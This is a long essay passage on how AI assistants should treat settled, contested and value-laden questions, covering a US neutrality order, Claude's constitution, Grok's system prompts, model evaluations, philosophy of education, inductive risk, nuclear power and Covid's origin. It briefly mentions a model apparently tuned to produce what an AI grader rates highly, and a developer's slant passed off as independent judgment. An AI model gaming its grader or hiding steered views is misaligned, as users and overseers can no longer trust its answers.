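The order allows agencies to buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be nonpartisan and not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks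 for them or can readily see them.

Read literally, the order separates facts from ideology much as OpenAI does, and an answer that plainly attributed global warming to humans would comply with the first principle. However, the only dogma the order names is one that conservatives dislike. On the same day, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended deleting references to climate change, misinformation and DEI from a federal framework for managing AI risks. A cautious vendor might wonder whether officials would see a blunt answer about the climate as truth-seeking or as dogma.

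In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for carrying out the order, most of which concerns paperwork. It told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and to update their procedures by March 2026. Vendors have to supply an acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model, instructions for users and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. The guidance doesn't specify a test for neutrality, so vendors have considerable freedom in how they show compliance. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* reports that companies have responded to the order by tuning their models against neutrality evaluations, and criticises the companies' tests as proprietary and opaque. That criticism is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and its instructions to the grader.

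### The objection that approval is not truth

People can approve of a false answer. Suppose 85% of one group and 35% of another approve of an accurate answer about the cause of global warming, while 62% and 60% approve of a vague answer about "many factors". Neither answer is more popular with both groups, so the rule of maximum equal approval selects the vague one. It would still select that answer no matter how strong the evidence became, as long as the second group disliked the conclusion.

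The researchers' main reply is that they designed the rule for other questions. They deliberately chose policy issues driven by values, with questions like "do you favor carbon taxes?", and set aside questions like "is climate change occurring?" On a question of value, an answer that both sides consider fair is a reasonable goal. The results from the 7,434 participants therefore provide no evidence that an assistant should balance its answers on settled questions.

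This reply works for the rule as tested, but policy questions also involve facts, such as what carbon dioxide does to the climate. A balanced answer can get those facts wrong and still please both sides. The researchers expect that this usually won't happen, because people will mark down misleading arguments from their opponents, which should push answers towards accuracy. They present this as a hypothesis for later work. One reason for doubt is the "hostile media effect", which they cite themselves. People with strong opinions see even-handed coverage as biased against them, so they may well mark down accurate arguments too.

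Deciding which views to include raises a similar difficulty. The researchers suggest allocating places by share of the population, so if an answer has room for five positions, any like-minded group that makes up a fifth of the population gets one. This rule is attractive for questions of value because it stops the developer from choosing which citizens' views count. But on the cause of global warming, it would give sceptics a place in any country where a fifth of the public shared their doubts, even though almost no climate scientists do. Wikipedia's rule on due weight avoids this problem because it ignores public opinion.

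The researchers also consider whether repeating bad ideas will spread them. They answer that an idea with enough believers to cause a public controversy has already spread, and that people whose views are shut out may turn against democracy. They would still exclude some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence. Their argument has some force when an assistant describes a view as one that many people hold. It has much less force when the assistant presents the view as one that might be true, and a user reading two paragraphs of equal length could easily miss the difference.

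In the most defensible version of this view, the assistant presents the range of expert opinion on the factual parts of a question and says how much support each position has. On the parts that depend on values, it presents views that reflect what people care about, without taking a side. OpenAI's written policy is roughly this. This version loses some of the view's original appeal, because someone at the company, or the model itself, must first decide which parts of a question are factual and how well the evidence settles them, and users who dislike the decision will call it steering.

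### Answers to the three example questions

If a user asked whether humans are the main cause of the warming since 1950, an assistant following this version would answer yes, because the range of informed opinion is so narrow. It would then discuss what informed people disagree about, such as how much warming to expect and what to do about it. If the user asked for the sceptics' best case, the assistant would present it and explain why few climate scientists accept it. A cruder version that gave each political camp a paragraph would repeat the mistake newspapers made in the 1990s.

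If a user asked whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, the assistant would explain the disagreement among economists and give the best evidence for each side, without taking a side itself. It would do so even if the user clearly favoured one side. One participant in the PARETO study wrote "I didn't think of it that way before" after reading Gemini's answer on the minimum wage.

The question of whether nuclear power is safe enough to expand suits this view best. The assistant would give the death rates for nuclear and coal as facts. It would then set out the case for expansion as a supporter would, stressing clean air and reliable low-carbon electricity, and the case against as an opponent would, stressing long-lived waste and the small chance of a disaster. It would not give its own verdict unless the user asked, and under Anthropic's guidelines it might decline even then.

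## The view that assistants should weigh the evidence themselves

Some people think an assistant should reach its own conclusions as well as report the consensus or the range of views. It would read the studies, judge what they show and tell the user, even when its answer differs from that of most experts. Anthropic and xAI have written versions of this idea into the instructions for their models.

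### Expert opinion as a proxy for evidence

Climate scientists believe the planet is warming because of thermometer and satellite measurements and the physics of carbon dioxide, not because other scientists agree. Laypeople use that agreement as a proxy for evidence that would take them years to learn. Hardwig justified trusting experts on the grounds that one person's time and intellect are too limited to check everything. That applies much less to a language model, which has trained on a large share of the published research and can read dozens more papers while the user waits.

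Probability theory gives the argument a precise form. Let H be a claim, E all the evidence the experts have, and X the experts' opinion. If the experts know about H only through E, then P(H | E, X) = P(H | E). Someone who has already weighed all of that evidence correctly learns nothing more about the claim from hearing the experts' opinion.

Expert opinion is also unknown on most of what users ask. Researchers have surveyed climate scientists about the cause of global warming many times, but hardly anyone surveys economists about whether one city's latest minimum wage increase closed restaurants there. An assistant that could only report expert opinion would have little to tell a user who asked about that city, even if three good studies existed.

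The authorities are sometimes wrong. In March 2020 the World Health Organization told the public that Covid-19 was not airborne. Scientists who study airborne particles disagreed, and in July, 239 researchers backed an appeal to take airborne spread seriously. The organization was slow to change its position. An assistant that had weighed the early reports of outbreaks in restaurants and choirs might have advised people to open windows months sooner.

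This view holds only if the assistant has the experts' evidence and weighs it as well as they do. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the experts get such questions right 90% of the time, the assistant gets them right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34% of questions, with the experts right on 27% and the assistant on 7%, so the assistant will be right in only about one in five disagreements. If its accuracy were 95%, it would be right in about two in three. So users should prefer an assistant's answer only if it is more accurate than the experts on that kind of question, and a less accurate assistant should treat disagreement with them as a sign that it has made a mistake.

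An assistant that has read everything in print can also still lack evidence that experts have. In 2021, several pooled analyses of ivermectin trials suggested that the drug greatly reduced deaths from Covid-19. One influential Egyptian trial was then withdrawn over signs that its data were unreliable, and much of the apparent benefit depended on trials like it. Large, careful trials later found little or no benefit. An assistant that accepted the early papers would have reported a strong result, but specialists who knew how such trials usually turn out had reason to be suspicious.

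### Claude's constitution

Anthropic announced its current constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026, and its website still carried the document in late November with nearly the same opening text. Anthropic uses it in training but warns in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's answers may not always live up to it.

Several passages in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) support independent judgment. One calls for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Uncertainty is calibrated when stated confidence matches how often the statements turn out to be true. An assistant can disagree with an official body without rejecting expert consensus, because the two can differ. In the dispute over whether Covid-19 was airborne, for example,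 an assistant could have contradicted the World Health Organization and still agreed with many of the relevant scientists.

A later passage, on courage, goes further and tells Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". The constitution doesn't define a good reason. Data the experts haven't seen would presumably count, as would an arithmetic mistake in an important study. Finding the minority's argument persuasive is a much weaker reason, because the experts have usually heard it too.

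The same passage condemns "epistemic cowardice", meaning "deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people". This rules out obscuring a fact with qualifications, such as telling a climate sceptic only that warming has "many factors". Claude doesn't have to give an opinion on everything, though. Elsewhere the constitution allows Claude to keep its opinions to itself and still count as honest, so it can openly decline to take a side on abortion.

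Much of the document fits the other two views. It says Claude should maintain factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics and should not create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. False balance creates that kind of impression. Askell and colleagues also think people can reasonably rely on a doctor, an encyclopaedia or an expert without checking the facts themselves, if they have good reason to think the source is reliable. These points would suit someone who wants assistants to state the consensus.

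The guidance for Claude also supports presenting a range of views. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on political questions, avoid unsolicited political opinions, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. It should be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people at once. It should also try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". So even for a model that judges for itself, consensus helps determine whether an answer needs several perspectives. But the passage doesn't specify whether the consensus is among experts or the public, which would make a great difference on global warming.

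These instructions can conflict. Suppose a user asks Claude for its conclusion about the minimum wage's effect on employment, and Claude has read the research and thinks it favours one side. Calibration and courage are reasons to say so, but the default of balance is a reason to only describe the dispute. Readers could reasonably disagree, but the best reading is probably that Claude may give its conclusion, because the user asked for it and the size of an effect on employment is not a political opinion. Anthropic chose to rely mostly on judgment instead of strict rules, and acknowledges in the constitution that this comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability".

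### xAI's instructions for Grok

xAI has taken a blunter approach. Its founder, Elon Musk, complained that Grok gave "woke" answers because it had learned from an internet "overrun with woke nonsense", as TechCentral reported. By May 2025 the company had published some of Grok's system prompts, which are instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. They told Grok to be extremely sceptical, to stick to truth-seeking and neutrality, and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

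xAI added the line about "politically incorrect" claims over the July 4 weekend that year, before Grok's antisemitic "MechaHitler" posts. According to PolitiFact, xAI also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. On July 9 Musk introduced a new model, Grok 4, as "maximally truth-seeking". A copy of its instructions from July 13 still permitted politically incorrect claims but now required empirical evidence for them, not just anecdotes.

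Taken literally, a rule that permits unpopular claims when the evidence supports them is close to Anthropic's passage on courage. A defender could add that models trained to avoid offence may need encouragement to state unwelcome facts. But whether a claim is politically incorrect doesn't affect whether it is true, and a model told to expect bias from one kind of source has partly reached its conclusion before looking at any evidence. Anthropic's instruction on experts doesn't specify which experts Claude should doubt or in which direction.

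The published line may not have caused the antisemitic posts. In its account of the episode, xAI quoted another instruction, which told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that this text did not appear in the history of the prompts xAI had published, so outsiders who had read every published instruction would still have missed one that mattered.

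### How well models judge evidence

The case for letting assistants disagree with experts depends on how well the assistants judge, and in some fields they now do extremely well. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, appeared in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, had yet to write about it in detail and knew of it only as a reported Lean proof made via Claude. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the model's judgment. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, describes a test of 50 unpublished physics research problems, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers could verify these answers too.

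Models do much worse where nobody can verify the answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers reviewed each set alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that the researchers were strongly confident about and where the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

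They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even the best result is hard to distinguish from luck. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, even though they are at the frontier on general tests of AI agents.

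Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it agreed on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in such pairs models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers its assigned question. Eighteen pairs are too few to prove much, but choosing between two answers to one question is roughly what an assistant must do when two studies conflict.

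TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. The experts weren't very consistent either, with an estimated agreement of 53% before they discussed the proposals. The low scores therefore don't show that the models were wrong, but there is not yet good evidence from this test that models are right when they disagree with experts, and the view needs that evidence.

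Results from other kinds of work are not much more encouraging. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", because it can solve extremely hard problems and still misunderstand what the user wanted.

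Some of the work in a dispute over a policy's effects can be checked. In the minimum wage debate, for example, an assistant can rerun a study's calculations, find a mistake in the code, or notice that the summary overstates the results, and any economist could confirm what it found. But the main disagreement is about which places make a fair comparison group. No program can verify that Pennsylvania shows what would have happened in New Jersey without the increase, because nobody observed New Jersey without it. Settling this question is much more like ranking research proposals than checking a proof.

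Policy disputes have an advantage over research proposals because new data keep arriving. Developers could give a model only the studies available up to some date and see how well it predicted the results of later ones. *IdeaTaste* (2026) used a similar design for a different purpose. Models read research published up to 2025 and proposed new projects, which the researchers compared with what the same fields published in 2026. The models' ideas matched that later work at only 18% of the human level. This measures whether a model can anticipate what scientists will work on, but a scientist can choose a popular project and still be wrong. Scoring predictions about wages or crime would be a much better test of whether an assistant's judgment is good enough to justify disagreeing with economists or criminologists.

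### The risk that judgment hides a developer's slant

A company could train an assistant to favour the company's politics and describe the result as the model's independent judgment. The other two views give outsiders something to compare an answer with, such as a survey of experts or the approval of people on each side. Bias is harder to detect in an assistant that is free to depart from both, because its developer can defend any odd answer by claiming that it reflects something the experts missed.

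One worry is that a single person could change what a widely used assistant treats as evidence. This may have happened with Grok. In February 2025, VentureBeat reported, users found that Grok's instructions told it to avoid sources that named Elon Musk or Donald Trump as major spreaders of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation.

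Critics on the right have a similar concern about Anthropic. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, focuses on the ethicists who shape Claude's idea of good judgment. A slant can also be unintended. Models learn from text that people chose to write, and then from graders who reward some answers over others. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Such a model could absorb the grader's political slant while everyone involved believed it was learning to reason.

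Supporters of independent judgment reply that an assistant can show its evidence. If it thinks most economists are wrong about something, it should say what they think, name the studies it relies on and explain why it reads them differently. Users can then look up the studies, or ask a rival assistant to look for flaws in the argument. This is a better safeguard than publishing the system prompt, because users can check whether a cited study contains the result, whatever hidden instructions the model had.

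The reply works well against invented evidence but less well against omissions. An assistant could cite five real studies that found job losses and leave out five equally good ones that found none, and every citation would be accurate. A user who knew the research well enough to notice the omission would have had little need to ask. Economists and journalists could notice it, but they don't see users' private conversations, so they would have to ask the model the same questions themselves and publish its answers. Stating the experts' view alongside the assistant's own helps most, because then even a user who can't assess the studies knows that the assistant is in the minority.

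### Answers to the three example questions

If a user asked whether humans are the main cause of the warming since 1950, an assistant following this view would say yes and start with the evidence, such as the cooling of the upper atmosphere. It would mention that nearly all climate scientists agree, as a check on its own reading of that evidence. If the user brought a new sceptical paper, the assistant would examine it instead of dismissing it as a minority view, and would very probably find that the paper did not explain the rest of the evidence.

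If asked whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, the assistant would give its own estimate. It might conclude that moderate increases usually eliminate few jobs and that the risk grows where local wages are low. It would say that this is its own reading, that economists disagree, and which comparison groups its conclusion depends on. Another company's assistant might weigh the same studies and conclude that the job losses are substantial. Given models' results on TASTE, a user would be wise to treat either estimate as one more opinion in the dispute.

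An assistant asked whether nuclear power is safe enough to expand would judge the factual parts for itself, including how far the record of old reactors applies to new designs. In its purest form, the view would also have the assistant say whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Claude's constitution would instead have Claude avoid volunteering a political opinion. That restraint makes sense here because reading more studies about reactors doesn't give a model special authority to decide how much risk people should accept.

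## How to tell whether a question is settled, contested or mixed with values

An assistant has to sort a question before it can follow any of these three views, because each treats settled, contested and value-mixed questions differently. Schoolteachers have the same task, and philosophers of education have argued for over forty years about how they should do it. In directive teaching, a teacher tries to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, while in non-directive teaching the teacher explains the claim and its rivals and lets pupils make up their own minds. In *Reading Task*, a guide for students, Aldridge (2026) warns against confusing this distinction with the choice between lecturing and discussion. A teacher can steer a discussion to a conclusion chosen in advance, and a chatbot can do the same even if it only asks questions.

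### Three criteria from the debate about schools

Under the behavioural criterion, a question is open if people disagree about it. A developer could apply this with an opinion poll, without judging who was right, and neither party could accuse the company of taking sides. But people disagree about almost anything. Robert Dearden, who discussed the criterion in 1981, objected that it would make even the shape of the Earth controversial. Tes, a British magazine for teachers, describes a school principal who allowed lessons to present information about the Holocaust but let students and parents "make decisions about it accordingly". The criterion also treats some questions as settled when they should be open. Historians still disagree about why so many cities around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed around 1200 BC, but the public doesn't argue about it, so a poll would find no dispute.

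Under the political criterion, a question is open if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as basic rights and liberties, don't entail an answer. Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, counts himself among its defenders. The argument for it is that state schools serve families of every religion and outlook, so they should promote only the values the state rests on. The philosopher Michael Hand replies that this confuses advice with force. A government shouldn't make anyone eat vegetables, but schools can still teach that vegetables are good for people. Hand's reply applies even more strongly to an assistant, because its users can end the conversation at any time. Anders and Shudak (2016), in *Criteria for Controversy*, add that the criterion's results change with public morality. On their account, divorce went from clearly wrong to controversial to clearly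 acceptable as attitudes changed, whatever the merits of the arguments.

Hand defends Dearden's epistemic criterion, under which a question is open if "contrary views can be held without those views being contrary to reason". Hand thinks the main aim of education is to make people think rationally. A teacher who stays neutral about a claim despite compelling evidence for it suggests to pupils that agreement matters more than evidence, and one who presses a claim on ambiguous evidence must be relying on something other than evidence to persuade them.

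In *When to Teach for Belief*, Tillson (2017) finds both arguments faulty. Pupils who get a maths problem without its solution don't conclude that it has none, and a teacher can honestly give good reasons for a belief that other people reasonably reject. Tillson defends the criterion on narrower grounds, for claims where being wrong seriously harms people. If doctors alone knew that smoking causes cancer, and they kept quiet because no patient had asked, that would be a moral failing. This argument applies well to assistants, since people often ask them about such claims.

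The main objection to the epistemic criterion is that somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Petrovic complains that standards of reason change over time and that Hand hasn't explained where the right ones come from. Tillson partly answers this by having teachers rely on agreement among the relevant experts, because few teachers could weigh the evidence for special relativity themselves. Anders and Shudak use expert disagreement itself as the test, provided the issue also matters in pupils' lives. Their test works tolerably well for empirical questions, if a handful of dissenters isn't enough to reopen a settled one.

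It works much less well for moral questions, which have no comparable body of experts. Hand still applied his criterion to one in 2007. He judged that none of three arguments that homosexual acts are wrong was rationally defensible, and concluded that schools should teach that such acts are acceptable. Many religious conservatives would call that steering, and an assistant built on Hand's reasoning would lose some of them as users. In *Revisited*, Hand (2026) surveys the objections to his position since 2008 and still defends it. A developer could adopt the criterion for empirical questions only and keep the assistant neutral on questions of pure value.

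The table applies the three criteria to several questions. "Open" means the assistant should not press an answer, and "closed" means it should state one.

| Question | Behavioural | Political | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are humans the main cause of the warming since 1950? | Open | Open | Closed |
| Is the modified food now on sale as safe to eat as other food? | Open | Open | Closed |
| Does a higher minimum wage reduce employment? | Open | Open | Open |
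| Is nuclear power safe enough to expand? | Open | Open | Open as a whole, closed in parts |
| Are same-sex relationships wrong? | Open | Closed | Closed, according to Hand |

Only the epistemic criterion distinguishes a settled question, such as the cause of global warming, from a contested one, such as the effect of the minimum wage. The political criterion leaves both open because a commitment to liberty implies nothing about carbon dioxide. Its defenders devised it for moral questions, so this is hardly their fault, but it makes the criterion useless for sorting factual ones.

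The behavioural criterion is still useful because an assistant needs to know that a user may have heard the opposite answer. The philosopher Emily Robertson, as the U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarizes her, distinguishes disputes between experts and the public, such as global warming, from disputes among experts alone, such as the one over the fallen Mediterranean cities. She reserves "maximum controversy" for persistent, emotional disputes on matters of public concern that also divide the experts, and the minimum wage fits that description. When the public disagrees with the experts, an assistant can explain its answer more carefully, but the disagreement isn't a reason to change the answer.

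### How values enter factual claims

Dearden also sorted controversies by their cause. People may have too little evidence, agree on what matters but weigh it differently, disagree about what is relevant, or hold different worldviews. He thought these disputes became harder to resolve in roughly that order. More data could settle a dispute caused by too little evidence, such as much of the argument about jobs and the minimum wage, but may do little to resolve the others.

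Value judgments also affect what researchers measure. In 2021 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour by 2025 would eliminate 1.4 million jobs and lift 900,000 people out of poverty. An assistant that reported only the job losses would be accurate but would leave most users thinking the policy was bad, while reporting only the poverty figure would make it seem good. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, argues that values are essential for deciding which questions are significant and which evidence is relevant, but that society should make those choices. Carrier advises scientists to state such values as separate premises without endorsing them. An assistant could do the same by saying that the first figure matters if the priority is jobs and the second if it is reducing poverty.

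Some words contain a value judgment that is easy to miss. "Safe," for example, usually means that the risk is low enough to accept. "Safer than" largely avoids that judgment, so the consensus on genetically modified food is best stated as a comparison. If a user asks whether the food is safe, an assistant can say yes and add that this means no riskier than the food people already eat. Refusing to use the word would be pedantic and would probably frighten people.

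### Inductive risk

Values may also affect how much evidence is enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Since no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want high confidence that a drug did not contain a lethal quantity of poison, but would accept less confidence that a batch of belt buckles was sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

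How sure we need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, A the loss from accepting it if it is false, and R the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected loss of (1 − p)A, and rejecting has an expected loss of pR, so accepting is better when p is greater than A/(A + R). If selling a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one, a drug company needs to be more than 99.9% sure that the drug is safe. If selling bad buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, a buckle maker needs to be more than 80% sure that the buckles are good.

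Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found such decisions much earlier in the research. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on its slides of female rats' livers. A pathologist re-examined the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed about the difficult slides and settled them by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after this last count.

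A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as a tumour will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, which may lead to needless regulation of industry. Counting none of them will make it look safer than it is, and people may get cancer as a result. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but here the rats on higher doses had other liver damage that revealed their dose. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which mistake would be worse.

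Jeffrey (1956) gave the best-known reply to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. He argued that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people choose the threshold for acting. Suppose a test makes it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine. A general scientific law has so many uses that the harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting it has no single value.

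Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability has that value, and must again decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. This argument is clever but not very troubling in practice, since a scientist can report a rough probability without treating it as certain. Douglas answers the reply better by pointing out that pathologists classify the slides before anyone calculates the risk from dioxin, so a regulator who sees only the final probability can't tell how they treated the borderline ones.

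However, the pathologists could publish two counts, one with the borderline slides and one without. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, list several philosophers who want scientists to state uncertainties or attach conditions to their claims in this way. They also argue that the mere possibility of error is no reason to bring in social values, and that doing so would make scientific disputes harder to resolve, because people have no agreed way to settle disputes about values. This seems right, but a long study involves hundreds of small decisions, and nobody could publish a separate result for every combination, so Douglas's point still holds for whatever the researchers leave out.

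Jeffrey's advice suits AI assistants because they rarely know what a user will do with an answer. On a contested question, an assistant can report how likely each answer is and mention any choice the researchers made that affects the result. But inductive risk doesn't mean every factual question is mixed with values. If a claim is 99% likely to be true, rejecting it makes sense only for someone who thinks wrongly accepting it would be more than 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. A person who rejects the human cause of global warming on those grounds is really objecting to climate policy.

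### Dividing the nuclear question

"Is nuclear power safe enough to expand?" contains at least five questions, and the evidence settles some of them far better than others.

Deaths per unit of energy are the easiest part. The website Our World in Data puts coal at about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear power at about 0.03. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 95,000 American homes use in a year. The most disputed number is the eventual death toll from Chernobyl, with estimates from a few thousand to about 60,000. Much of the difference depends on whether very small doses of radiation cause cancer, a question much like one that Douglas describes for dioxin. But the world's reactors have generated something like 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even 60,000 deaths would add only 0.6 per terawatt-hour, and coal would still be about forty times as deadly. The comparison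 with coal is therefore settled, even though the Chernobyl figure is contested. The death rates for nuclear, wind and solar power are too close for the differences to matter much.

The probability of another serious nuclear accident is contested. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima make five severe accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000. With about 440 reactors running, that rate would mean one accident worldwide every nine years. Engineers who add up the chances of each component failing get much lower figures for modern designs. If the true rate were one in 100,000, there would be an accident about every 230 years. The historical rate comes mostly from old designs, and a single tsunami caused three of the five accidents, but the engineers' calculations can leave out failures that nobody thought of. An assistant should give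 both estimates and explain why they differ.

Questions about nuclear waste can be settled, contested or matters of value. It is settled that operators have stored used fuel in pools and steel-and-concrete casks for decades with very little harm to the public. Most specialists also favour burying it deep underground, as Finland has prepared to do in rock more than 400 metres down. How well the containers and rock will hold for 100,000 years is somewhat contested, because researchers can only model it. Whether it is fair to leave the risk to people who got none of the electricity is a question of values.

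Cost isn't strictly about safety, but it matters to whether to expand nuclear power, since money spent on reactors can't go to anything else. Recent American experience is bad. The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost about $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion, and started up seven years late. Those are settled facts about one project, but future cost is contested. South Korea has built reactors far more cheaply, and experts disagree about whether other countries could match it and whether a low-carbon grid would be cheaper with or without nuclear power.

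Whether to accept a risk of rare disasters is a question of values. Suppose one source of electricity kills 100 people every year, and another has a 1% chance each year of killing 10,000. Both cause an average of 100 deaths a year. Someone who knows the averages are equal may still prefer the steady 100, because a disaster can also empty towns and destroy communities, as when more than 150,000 people left their homes around Fukushima. Someone else may reply that 100 deaths are just as bad when they attract little attention.

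This division also helps with loaded versions of the question. If a user writes that nuclear power is obviously a death trap, the assistant can say that the record contradicts this without adding that the country should build more reactors. If a supporter writes that only ignorant people oppose nuclear power, the assistant should say that some opponents accept the death rates and object on other grounds.

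### How the question of Covid-19's origin changed

The status of a question, such as the origin of Covid-19, can change as evidence comes in, so an assistant that classifies questions permanently will eventually get some wrong.

In early 2020 there were reasons to suspect that COVID-19 had a natural origin. Two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had come from animals, and many of the first known patients in Wuhan had links to a market that sold live wild animals. But Wuhan also has a leading laboratory for research on bat coronaviruses. In February, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. They had no evidence that could rule out a laboratory accident, though their statement looked like a consensus. With SARS, researchers had found a nearly identical virus in market animals within months, but this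 time nobody had found an infected animal. An assistant should have said that past outbreaks made a natural origin more likely, that a laboratory accident was possible, and that no one had yet done the work needed to tell which had happened.

It should also have separated the claim that a researcher had caught the virus by accident from the claim that China had built it as a weapon. Many commentators conflated the two. Little evidence supported the weapon theory even then, and in August 2021 the US intelligence agencies jointly judged it false, though they disagreed about almost everything else on the virus's origin. The weapon question was then nearly settled, while the possibility of an accident remained open.

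The apparent agreement about a laboratory accident broke down in 2021. In March a joint team from the World Health Organization and China called a laboratory origin "extremely unlikely", but the organization's director-general said that all the hypotheses still needed study. In May, 18 scientists wrote to the journal *Science* to ask for a proper investigation of both theories. Most of the intelligence agencies that took a position leaned towards a natural origin, and one leaned towards the laboratory. By then an assistant should have called the question contested and mentioned that China had not released important records, rather than repeating "extremely unlikely" as the scientific consensus.

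In 2022 two papers in *Science* strengthened the case that the COVID-19 pandemic began at the Huanan market in Wuhan. They reported that the earliest known cases clustered around the market, including patients with no known connection to it, and that the virus had probably jumped from animals to people at least twice. Critics replied that doctors had looked hardest for cases near the market, which could have produced the cluster. An assistant should have told users that the evidence had moved towards a natural origin and included the criticism.

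In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that COVID-19 was more likely to have a research-related origin than a natural one. In June an expert group at the World Health Organization concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had withheld. On that evidence, an assistant should say that a natural origin is more likely and that the question remains contested. It should report the CIA's judgment as the view of an intelligence agency that has published little of its reasoning.

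Most people who ask where the virus came from don't have to act on the answer, so an assistant loses little by leaving the question open. But a government writing safety rules for virus laboratories needs to know how likely an accident is. The experts surveyed in 2024 put the chance of a research accident at about one in five on average. That is far too low for an assistant to say an accident happened, but it may be more than enough to justify stricter rules.

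## How agreement among experts is measured

Researchers measure expert agreement mainly by counting published papers, surveying researchers, polling a standing panel, or asking a committee to assess the evidence. The one-in-five estimate for a laboratory accident is the average answer of 168 people to one questionnaire. Different respondents or wording might have produced another number. An assistant that quotes "97% of scientists" without knowing which method produced the figure can mislead people even when the underlying claim is true.

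### Counting published papers

Researchers count papers by searching a database of journals, reading each paper's abstract (the summary at the start) and recording whether it supports the claim. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) published the best-known count, *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*. They searched for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change" and had 11,944 abstracts after removing irrelevant ones. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate scepticism, rated the abstracts on a seven-point scale, from stating that humans are the main cause of recent warming to stating that humans cause less than half of it.

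Two volunteers rated each abstract without seeing its authors, journal or date. They disagreed at first on about a third of the abstracts, then compared reasons and could change their ratings. A third person settled the 16% of abstracts on which they still differed. The final ratings were 3,896 abstracts that endorsed human causation, 78 that rejected it, 40 that called the cause uncertain and 7,930, about two thirds, that took no position.

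The famous figure of 97.1% leaves out the abstracts that took no position. Other choices give very different results from the same ratings:

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements among abstracts that took a position | 3,896 of 4,014 | 97.1% |
| Endorsements among all abstracts | 3,896 of 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Abstracts that did not reject human causation | 11,866 of 11,944 | 99.3% |
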